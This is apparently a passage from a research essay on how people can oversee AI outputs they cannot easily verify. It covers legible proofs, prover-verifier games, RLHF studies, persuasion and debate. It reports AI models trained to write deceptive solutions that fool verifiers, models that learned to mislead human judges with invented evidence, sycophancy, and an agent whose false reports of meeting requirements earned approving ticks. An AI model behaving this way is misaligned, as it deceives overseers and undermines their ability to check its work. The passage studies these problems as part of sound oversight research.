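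When a proof is certified but not understood, people lack its ideas. Weatherall and Wolfson describe a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, in which an oracle correctly answers every mathematical question. Rav thought this would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent its concepts and methods while looking for proofs. In Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow asks whether readers would be satisfied with a verified proof they couldn't understand of P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture about the limits of computers. Many mathematicians would say no, but they could still decide, for good reasons, whether to accept the theorem, which is all that oversight requires here.

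Suppose an AI system writes two million lines of code to run a region's power grid, and nobody reads them. Three cables share the load of a city that uses 700 megawatts, and each can safely carry 400. The engineers specify that no cable may ever carry more than 400 megawatts as long as at most one is out of service. With all three working, each carries about 233 megawatts, and if one fails, the other two carry 350 each. The AI system proves that its program meets the specification, and every kernel accepts the proof.

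Then an ice storm brings down two cables. The last one can't carry 700 megawatts, so the program should cut off at least 300 megawatts of demand and spare the hospitals. It might do that, but it might also black out the whole city or overload the last cable until that fails too. The proof doesn't rule out any of these outcomes, because it assumes that at most one cable is out of service.

De Millo and colleagues warned of something like this, a "Titanic effect" in which people who believe a system can't fail remove its safeguards, so that when it does fail, the failure is catastrophic. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, who had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected verified programs not to have any. An AI system rewarded only for satisfying the verifier is likewise not rewarded for handling the case of two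 broken cables sensibly. An engineer who had read the code might have noticed the omission.

During the storm, the operators also need to know what the program will do if they reconnect a cable or switch off a district, and they may have only minutes to decide, so they can't wait for a new program and proof. Afterwards, investigators will ask why a particular hospital lost power. The engineers can explain what they required and what they forgot to require, but not why the program cut power to that hospital.

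So the argument is much stronger for the grid, although it still doesn't show that somebody must understand all two million lines. The engineers could simulate the loss of two cables before they install the program. They could also write a short emergency program, understanding every line, that takes over whenever fewer than two cables are working. That would cover the ice storm. But they would have to decide in advance when it takes over, and a failure that none of them had imagined might never trigger it.

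## Making correct outputs readable

The engineers in the ice storm would have been better off with a program they could read. To make an AI system's work readable, developers can train the system to write for readers weaker than itself, or somebody can rewrite the work afterwards. Researchers have tried such training on school arithmetic, and the Riemann proof was rewritten within five days of its release.

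### Why correct answers become unreadable

In April 2025, in *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth compared Lean proofs written by AI systems with her own cleaned-up versions. Much of the AI-written code was irrelevant. The developers had trained the systems only to produce proofs, without rewarding short or good ones. One problem is to find integers x and y such that y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. In her version, Macbeth states that y² can't be more than 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and then has the computer try each case. A person can follow this without watching the computer work. Macbeth says that proofs with a few steps that each call a standard algorithm are hard to write but easy to read.

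*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can make a model's solutions harder to read. The OpenAI researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged solutions from before the training reliably, but they were slower and made more mistakes with later ones, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where an overseer is most needed.

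### Training against a small verifier

The remedy that Kirchner and colleagues tested is a *prover-verifier game*, which Anil and colleagues had tried on toy problems in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or deceptive ("sneaky", in the paper). Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and always convince the verifier, and no deceptive prover can convince it of a wrong answer. Training proceeds in rounds:

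1. The researchers show the verifier correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and train it to score the correct ones higher. They know the right answers, so they know which solutions are which.
2. They train the prover against this verifier. In the helpful role it earns a reward for solutions that are convincing and correct, and in the deceptive role for solutions that are convincing and incorrect. A solution less convincing than the average for its problem earns a penalty in either role.
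3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's examples and start again with fresh copies of both models. The next verifier therefore learns from the tricks that fooled the last one.

Suppose Ann has 12 apples, three times as many as Ben, and the question is how many they have together. Ben has 4, so the answer is 16. In an early round, a deceptive prover might write that 12 + 4 = 19. In a later round, it might write that Ben has 3 × 12 = 36 apples, which makes 48 in total. The arithmetic is right, and the only mistake is in turning the words into an equation. Kirchner and colleagues found that early deceptive solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had flaws of this subtler kind.

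The verifier also became harder to fool. When the researchers trained separate deceptive provers to attack it, the attacks took longer to succeed after each round. None succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a trained verifier that had used a hundredth of the prover's computing power. The researchers caution that these attacks were far from exhaustive.

Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover performed poorly and its writing was hard to read. With an equally large verifier, the prover performed well but its writing was hard for people to read, perhaps because a deceptive prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The small verifier stands in for a human reader, so a person who oversees a vastly stronger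 system may be in the same position as the verifier that was too small.

### The legibility tax

Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging its work. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as they had been before training, and many more of them were correct. No person had taken part in the training, so the researchers were surprised that writing for a small model also helped people. This benefit to people is the best evidence for the method, because there are too few human readers to judge every answer during training.

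The contractors also became worse at spotting the deceptive prover's errors, although that part of the study had design flaws. A developer who trains a model this way therefore also trains it to write errors that people miss. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using those errors to train AI critics.

The experiment tested only part of readability. The contractors had to say whether a solution was correct, but didn't have to explain why it worked or predict how the answer would change if Ann had 15 apples. The method also needs known answers for training, and the problems were easy and similar. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that models trained to write clearly would also do so on problems without known answers, but they didn't test this.

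Readability also came with lower accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the readable model and 80% for the model trained only to be correct. This difference is the *legibility tax*. The readable model gave twice as many wrong answers, which few customers would accept in return for clearer answers.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model find the answer by any method and training a second to write it up. Kim and Lee did this by first training a solver only to be correct, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer.

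| Model | Correct answers on the test |
|---|---|
| Solver, trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the tax, but the comparison with the ordinary game is probably too favourable to the translator. Kim and Lee's ordinary prover had no room to reason before it wrote its solution, and they acknowledge that this may explain much of its low score. Their models were also small and dated from 2023 and 2024. More importantly, they observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but they tested no human readers to see whether people could judge them more accurately.

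### Rewriting the Riemann proof

In the talk, Macbeth also recalled a "nightmare" that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich had described in 2023, in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of incomprehensible code. The real proof was 17 times as long. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge admitted that he had deliberately let the code grow because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

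The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on the number theory blog Persiflage (2026), disagrees, because a proof can now exist without its author understanding it, and throwing it away would help nobody. The post compares Alpöge to someone who found a book on a shelf that everyone can now try to read. People began shortening the proof as soon as they had it, which supports the post's view.

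Volunteers started by deleting code. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only 6.6% of the code belonged to the final argument. The rest built up the theory that the argument needs, much of which Mathlib lacked. Software could find code that the main theorems never use, but removing all of it would have shortened the proof by only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Deletion does little to shorten detours, because the proof uses the code in them. Similarly, a road trip from London to Oxford via Edinburgh can only be shortened by planning a different route. 王 (2026), in *全球数学界继续用AI攻克黎曼猜想*, reports that Buzzard saw many such detours in the proof. Another group, with more than 100 members and several teams of AI agents, removed about 500,000 lines, or 3%.

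On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a complete rewrite in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code. The readable edition has about 300,000, along with explanatory notes and a navigation guide. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented computer, while the rewrite takes one or two hours on a machine with 12 processor cores. Rewriting the code for readers therefore also let many more people compile it, though not run the full set of checks.

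The kernels verified that the rewrite proved the same theorem statements as the original, so nobody had to compare the two line by line. Ordinary summaries have no equivalent check.

The two editions suggest that length is only part of readability, because the same team used four times as many lines when it was writing for people. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) proposes a better measure than plain length by counting a proof's length after taking for granted everything in a library of concepts that readers share. A proof that uses the word "prime" is shorter than one that spells out the definition each time. Letovsky also suggests looking for patterns that recur within a proof and naming each one.

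If people need a developer's own AI to make the developer's outputs readable, they depend on the developer for their understanding as well as for the result. 王 reports Buzzard as saying that the episode shows technology companies' "unfair advantage", since Anthropic's employees had the strongest models and vast computing power and quickly overtook the volunteers.

### How much people could explain by early December

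*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it.

The estimate is about sums over the primes up to x, minus their expected size. It shows that certain combinations of these sums never rise much above the square root of x over very long ranges of x that start as far out as one likes.

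The next step shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of the line where the zeros are supposed to lie, at 0.5 on the horizontal axis, would contradict this estimate. Each zero makes the sums swing, and the swings grow faster the further right the zero is. With a zero at 0.7, they would grow like x^0.7 instead of x^0.5. When x is a million, x^0.5 is 1,000 and x^0.7 is about 16,000. The gap keeps widening as x grows, so the sums would eventually exceed the limit, which means there can be no such zero.

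The last step uses symmetry. Apart from the well-understood exceptions, every zero on one side of the line has a mirror image on the other. Since none of these zeros are on the right, none are on the left either, so they all lie on the line.

People couldn't yet explain why the estimate is true. Rubinstein wrote an explanatory draft with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it had grown to 265 pages. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate and works through the simplest case of the construction in full. It reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses, stated in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright, so it doesn't prove the estimate.

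*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein and gives a shorter derivation. It needs only an average of a sum over primes, sampled at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Holtz states in the abstract that the paper doesn't derive the arithmetic bound it relies on. Twelve days after the release, readers could learn from these accounts how the hypothesis follows from a statement about primes, but they still had to go to the Lean code to find out why that statement holds.

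On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk by the number theorist Jack Thorne, covered in Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard, who had recently said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Nobody knows how long a full explanation will be. Jay estimates under 1,300 pages, scaling down Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages in proportion to the code. Landymore gives the true length as 60,000 pages, which by the same method would make the explanation about 310 pages. This looks too short, because Rubinstein's draft is already nearly that long and leaves out the hardest part. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports that Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas. The speed of the rewrite is a reason to hope it will take less time, but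 explaining code is a different job from shortening it, and the work of explaining had barely reached the stage of an estimate.

### When the explanation is wrong

A readable explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it gives reasons that don't support the result. The certificate for the original proof guarantees the conclusion but not the explanation, so a bad explanation of the Riemann hypothesis would still end in a true statement. Similarly, a schoolchild who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets the right answer, but someone who learns that method will cross out the threes in 13/39 and get 1/9 instead of 1/3.

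Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver. That is a reasonable test for word problems, where a wrong argument usually leads to a wrong number. It is useless for theorems, because the conclusion is known in advance. A translated proof of the Riemann hypothesis would pass if it ended by stating that the hypothesis is true, even if the rest was nonsense.

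An explanation of a theorem can use a completely different argument from the original proof and be just as good, as long as its steps are true and lead to the conclusion. Once someone writes each step as a formal statement, a proof assistant's kernel can check that every step is a theorem and that together the steps imply the result.

The illustrated guide does part of this. It divides the proof into 14 components, links every step to particular lines of Lean code and marks what a kernel has checked. In one case, two kernels confirmed that the Riemann hypothesis follows if the estimate about primes is assumed. A reader can therefore be sure that the explanation is right to place the difficulty in that estimate. Only some of the steps within the estimate have been checked separately in this way.

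Rubinstein's draft could gain the same protection. If someone wrote his thirteen hypotheses in Lean and derived each from the certified proof, the draft would be a complete argument with thirteen steps that are proved but not yet understood, which mathematicians could study one at a time. Until then, readers have to trust that his classical wording matches what the code proves, and small mismatches are easy to miss.

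Sernau's readable edition has a similar gap. Lean's kernel checks the code but ignores the comments. Lean will accept the file even if a comment gives a lemma's error bound as the square root of x when the lemma gives only x^0.6. A careful reader can catch this by comparing the comment with the lemma's statement, which is much easier than checking the lemma's proof.

Unfaithful explanations do more harm when people use them to predict what a program will do. Suppose an AI system explains its power-grid program by saying that hospitals are always the last to lose power. Operators will rely on this during a storm. The engineers can ask for a proof that the program has this property, which makes the explanation part of the specification. They can also ask for a second, readable program and a proof that both programs give the same commands in every situation. They could then install the readable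 program instead of the original, unless the readable one runs too slowly.

Other explanations have no certificate to be checked against. Kirchner and colleagues note that legibility in their sense lets people check a solution but doesn't cover how the prover reasoned about it, so a readable solution may be unrelated to how the model found the answer. A kernel can't confirm that an idea is the important one or that a method will work on other problems. It also can't confirm an explanation of a business strategy, because the strategy has no certificate to compare the explanation with.

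### Results with no short explanation

Some correct results may have no short explanation. The millionth decimal digit of π is 1. Anyone can learn a method for calculating it, but as far as anyone knows, the calculation is the only explanation for why that digit is 1.

Some short statements have only extremely long proofs. Suppose a formula could take the length of any theorem and give a limit on the length of its shortest proof. People could then solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops. They would write the statement "this program stops", calculate the limit and search every proof up to that length. If the program does stop, a record of its run proves the statement, so the search would find a proof. If the search found none, the program would run forever. No method can determine this for every program, so for any formula that calculates a limit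 from a theorem's length, however generous, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds the limit.

This doesn't show that any particular famous theorem is like that. The Riemann proof probably isn't an extreme case, since five days of work cut it by more than 99%. McBurnett quotes Tao as hoping that mathematicians will put more effort into giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". The length of a hard theorem's first proof is often a poor guide to the length of the right one. But nobody can be sure in advance that a short proof exists, and the argument from the halting problem means that no general procedure will settle the question for every theorem.

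Even when a result really depends on thousands of separate cases, people can understand the overall argument, as with the four-colour theorem. An overall understanding is less useful for a program. An operator who understands the general plan of two million lines of code still won't know what the program will do in tonight's storm if that storm is one of the special cases.

Many different programs can run a power grid, so engineers can pick one that is simple enough to explain, even if it wastes a little more electricity than the best program the AI system could write. Mathematicians don't have this choice, because they can't exchange the Riemann hypothesis for a similar theorem with a nicer proof.

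## Readable outputs that nobody can confirm

People can understand an output and still have no way to tell whether it is right. Suppose a town council asks an AI system whether to build a flood wall, and the system writes a clear 40-page report in favour. Every councillor can explain why the wall would help and predict how the advice would change if the river were lower, but the council has no affordable way to check the report.

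### Five reasons why people can't check

A single report can contain claims that people can't check for quite different reasons:

| Obstacle | Claim in the report | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome lies in the future | The river will flood the town at least twice by 2050 | Waiting, but the council has to decide now |
| The evidence is out of reach | A dam in the country upstream will release water during storms | Access to the operator's plans |
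| Checking costs too much | 4,000 soil measurements show that the ground can support the wall | Money, time or tools |
| The reader lacks the expertise | Water won't seep under the foundations | Hiring an engineer |
| The question turns on contested values | Saving the old town is worth flooding more farmland | A vote, though it can't show who is right |

If checking one soil measurement takes half an hour, checking all 4,000 takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of work for one engineer. Ten engineers could finish in five weeks, and a program that compared the report with the laboratory's records might need only minutes. Enough money, time or better tools would remove this obstacle.

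Money also makes up for a lack of expertise, as long as someone for hire knows more about foundations than the AI system does, which may stop being true as AI systems improve. Money sometimes helps with missing evidence too. The dam's operator might share its plans for a fee, but nobody can recover flood records that burned a century ago.

People can't confirm today what the river will do by 2050, whatever money and tools they have, though better models can narrow the range of plausible forecasts. If the forecast is a probability, even waiting may not show whether it was right. If the system puts the chance of a flood at 70% and no flood comes, the forecast may still have been right, since it allowed a 30% chance of no flood. People need a long series of forecasts to judge, so they can check whether about 70 in every 100 events given a 70% chance actually happen.

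When people disagree about values, more information may not settle the disagreement. Milder versions of this problem occur in everyday work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Three participants noticed that ticket prices varied from day to day, and they disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. An agent can ask one family what it prefers, but asking doesn't resolve a disagreement among the residents of a whole town.

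Several obstacles often apply to the same output, and an AI developer's argument that its system is safe can face all five. An output can also mix easily checked facts with judgements that are hard to check. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, describe an AI assistant that reviews code. An engineer can look up the documentation it cites, but can't look up whether it weighs speed against readability as an expert would. The researchers attribute this to the effort involved, because people rarely write down how they reach such judgements. They propose recording each pattern of reasoning with its evidence and limits, so that one expert can check it for everyone who relies on it later. That would spread the work of checking, but it wouldn't confirm a prediction in advance or settle a dispute about farmland.

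### Is checking easier than producing?

One general argument that people can oversee AI systems more capable than themselves is that overseers only have to judge the work, which is usually easier than doing it. Someone who couldn't have written a good answer may still recognise one.

The argument holds for some problems, such as factoring. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that finding two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds sudoku. A completed grid needs only 27 quick checks, one for each row, column and box. Wei also mentions that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but people can quickly see whether it works.

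The website is a weaker example than the other two, because a visitor can see whether photographs load but not whether the site stores passwords safely. To confirm that nobody can steal the passwords, the visitor would have to rule out every possible attack, including those that nobody has thought of.

A small puzzle with the numbers 3, 9, 14, 22 and 31 shows why claims of this kind are harder to check. Pointing to 14 and 31 is enough to show that some of the numbers add up to 45. Showing that none of them add up to 50 is harder because there is no example to point to, and the obvious method is to try all 32 selections. A list of 60 numbers has more than a billion billion selections. Cleverer methods shorten the search, but nobody knows one that stays quick for long lists of large numbers. An overseer who wants to know that a plan has no dangerous flaw faces a problem like showing that no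 selection adds up to 50.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, thinks the general argument fails for most of the work people want to delegate. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defends the argument. Wentworth writes that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, he would find flaws he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. Buyers overlook these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects that when people delegate AI safety research to AI systems, the results will likewise look good but have important flaws that the people in charge don't know to look for.

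Some flaws stay hidden even after they cause a failure. Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product fails at launch, a worker may never learn whether their part was to blame. Similarly, if the river floods the town despite the wall, the council may not be able to tell whether the forecast, the design or the builders were at fault.

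Defenders of the argument reply that Wentworth has refuted the claim that checking is easy, while they claim only that it is easier than producing. His refrigerator may have hidden flaws, but noticing that it keeps food cold is far easier than building a better one. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* adds that buyers want to make their lives better and don't need to find every possible improvement.

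This is a good reply about refrigerators, because a buyer who misses a flaw usually loses only some money or comfort. It is less reassuring when one missed flaw could flood a town. The council then needs a reliable check, and a check can miss the flaw even if it is much easier than designing a wall.

A better reply is that overseers don't have to find the flaws themselves. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a second AI model points to a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real. The history of the four-colour theorem supports this. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method fails. Other mathematicians could then confirm the flaw by working through that one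 map.

Marro and colleagues use the word "witness" for evidence, such as Heawood's map, that proves an error and that people can check without examining the whole answer. They use witnesses to compare AI models, and warn that this method suits some subjects poorly, including those where the evaluation is subjective. In the flood report, a soil measurement with a misplaced decimal point has a witness. An overly pessimistic forecast may have none until 2050, and no witness can show that the council cares too little about farmland. Critics can therefore help most when the obstacle to checking is cost or a lack of expertise.

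An overseer can also refuse work that is too hard to check and ask for something simpler. This deals with outputs that look confusing, but not with outputs that look right but are wrong, which become more common if training rewards an AI system for producing outputs that look right.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens, using two small models that are now far out of date. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both with rewards meant to imitate human approval. The question-answering model's rewards came from models that had learned from people's judgements. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found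 that people mostly judge programs by trying a few simple tests.

The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. The 35 people who judged the answers about passages had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run tests of their own. The training made people approve of more answers but barely increased the number of correct ones. People also accepted wrong answers much more often:

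| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The change came from more misleading answers, not from less careful checking. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before the training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its wrong arguments were more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs were also harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

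Researchers often cited this as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems with it in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions became impossible to answer. The model that scored the answers never saw the passages at all, so it couldn't have rewarded correct answers, and the system couldn't learn to give them.

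Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with the full passages and a newer model, which could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about the same as guessing, to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, where the software had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

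In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, members of the original team defend their design by saying that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They say they withheld the passages from the scoring model because human raters don't have time to check long sources either.

The critics are right that the experiment is little evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people. A developer who has the passages should use them, and a model may then score best by learning to find the right answer. But the flaw in the experiment resembles the situation this section is about. Nobody who rates the flood report today can look up what the river will do, so the rating, like the scoring model's verdict, can depend only on how the text reads and not on whether it is right. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI system that writes a forecast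 may have good evidence, whereas the model in the experiment usually had too little text.

Training for other qualities that users like can also reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) found that models retrained to sound warmer were less reliable and more likely to agree with users' existing beliefs.

### Showing people how the system worked

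If people can't check an answer, they could instead look at the steps that led to it. In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used an AI agent that searched the web and displayed a record of its actions, with screenshots.

In the first study, ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. The agent's most common mistake was to estimate the price of a child's ticket when it couldn't find the real one. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

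The second study compared shorter ways of presenting the record. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. The tasks differed between displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is easy to approve, but the mistake was usually in how the agent had carried out one of the steps.

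For the third study, the researchers built a new display that combined the full record with the requirements and assumptions. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of 48, which the researchers don't regard as meaningful. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64.

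The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting. The researchers prepared these ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so false reports got ticks too. The ticks looked like the results of a check, but they were only as reliable as that account. The study had too few participants to show how large the effect on confidence is, but it does show that a display can be quicker to use and more popular without making people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

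### What being convinced is worth

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. They shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

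The study measured opinions about policy, so it doesn't show that the AI misled anyone. People ought to change their minds when they hear a good argument. But oversight becomes harder if a system can win agreement for almost any position, because a reader's agreement is then weaker evidence that the position is right.

Suppose a reader thinks a system's claims are as likely to be true as false. If the system convinces the reader of 90% of its true claims and 30% of its false ones, then 75% of the claims that convince the reader are true. Now suppose a more persuasive system convinces the reader of 95% of its true claims and 85% of its false ones. Only about 53% of the claims that convince the reader are then true, barely more than the 50% the reader assumed at the start. The reader may feel just as certain in both cases.

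A system can be persuasive without being especially capable. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, in which researchers found that developers can train very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge commercial ones. So a council that found the flood report unusually convincing would have little reason to infer that its author knew a lot about rivers.

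### Reviewers who couldn't have done the work

A persuasive argument is most likely to mislead readers who don't know what it leaves out. Suppose an AI system forecasts the number of fish in a lake. There are 100 now, and the number has doubled every year, so there will be 102,400 in ten years. A reviewer can follow every step and confirm the arithmetic. A biologist would ask how many fish the lake can feed, which the forecast leaves out. If the answer is 5,000, the forecast is badly wrong.

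*Ascertaining Learning* uses the choice between these two kinds of growth, unlimited and limited, as an example of work that is hard to check. Reviewing such work may take more competence than doing it, because a plausible error can be harder to catch than to avoid. The paper also cites research in which undergraduates judged whether purported proofs were valid. Their accuracy could be poor, and they sometimes relied on format, symbols or apparent authority instead of the logic.

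Programmers face a similar problem. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from coding agents and the most trouble reviewing the agents' work. The people who benefit most from delegating to agents may therefore be the least able to supervise them. Tests may not help, because the agent often writes them along with the code, and a requirement it overlooked may be missing from both.

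Reviewers need to know what to look for, but they don't always need to be able to do the work themselves. Diners can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to cook. An engineer might need three months to design a flood wall but only two days to review someone else's design, because they already know what usually goes wrong. Experts can share some of this knowledge. A biologist could write a checklist for reviewing forecasts of animal populations, including a question about food, and people who had never studied a lake could use it. The checklist would fail only when a forecast left out something important that the biologist hadn't thought of.

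People usually acquire this knowledge by doing the work, which becomes a problem once AI does the work instead. *Ascertaining Learning* cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Automation takes over the routine parts of a job and leaves people to monitor the machine, but they lose the skills they need for monitoring because they no longer practise them.

The paper also describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students. Compared with students who had no AI tutor, those with unrestricted access to one did better on practice problems but worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose tutor gave hints and withheld answers didn't do worse on the exam. This was one short study of teenagers, so it is weak evidence about engineers, but it suggests that the way people use AI affects whether they can still judge its work.

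The town council can still hire an engineer who has built flood walls. If an AI system designed something that no living engineer could have designed, the council could not hire anyone who knew which questions to ask. It would have to get those questions from another AI system, as in debate, and then decide which system to believe.

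## Two AI systems arguing before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue until their disagreement comes down to something the human judge can check. If two AI advisers disagree about a flood wall, for example, the council could check that point itself instead of believing the adviser that sounds better.

In the simplest version, both systems see a question and answer it. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors. People don't have to judge every debate, because developers can train a reward model on their verdicts. After training, users can ask a system a question and take its answer without holding a debate.

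The method depends on a hypothesis that Irving and colleagues put in one line: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

### Adding up a million payments

Suppose a charity's ledger lists 1,048,576 payments. One system, Alice, claims they add up to £52,000,100. The true total is £52,000,000, and the other system, Bob, disputes the claim.

Bob asks for the subtotals of the two halves of the ledger. The judge can check one addition, so Alice's subtotals have to add up to its claimed total, which means at least one of them must be false. Alice says £26,100,000 and £25,900,100. Bob has also added up the payments and found that the second figure is £100 too high, so it disputes that one. Alice must now split that half into two quarters, and the extra £100 has to go into at least one of them. After 20 rounds only one payment is left. Alice says it was £150, but the judge looks it up in the ledger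 and finds £50.

The judge has done 20 additions and looked up one payment. Reading the whole ledger at one payment per second would have taken 12 days without a break. Alice could have spread the error over several payments, but that would only have given Bob more false subtotals to choose from. If Alice's total had been right, Bob would have ended up disputing a payment that matched the ledger.

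The AI system Bob needs to be about as good at arithmetic as its opponent, Alice. The judge can be worse at arithmetic but needs a ledger that neither system can alter. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

Most questions don't divide into halves, but a debate can still narrow them down. In an example from the same paper, a person asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The person might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the person's mind. The person hears one line of argument instead of every possible argument about Alaska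 and Bali. A beginner watching two masters play the board game Go is in a similar position, because the beginner can count the score at the end without being able to judge the moves.

### What a weak judge can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about which questions debate could let a judge settle. Its judge is a computer program that can do only quick checks, so on its own it can answer only easy questions. One powerful system can help by supplying evidence that is quick to check, such as a large number's factors. But if no selection from a long list of numbers adds up to 50, the system usually can't give the judge a quick way to check that. The judge can settle this question too if the system has an opponent. Alice says that there is no such selection, and Bob wins if he can produce one.

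Each further exchange of replies lets the judge settle harder questions. With enough exchanges, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

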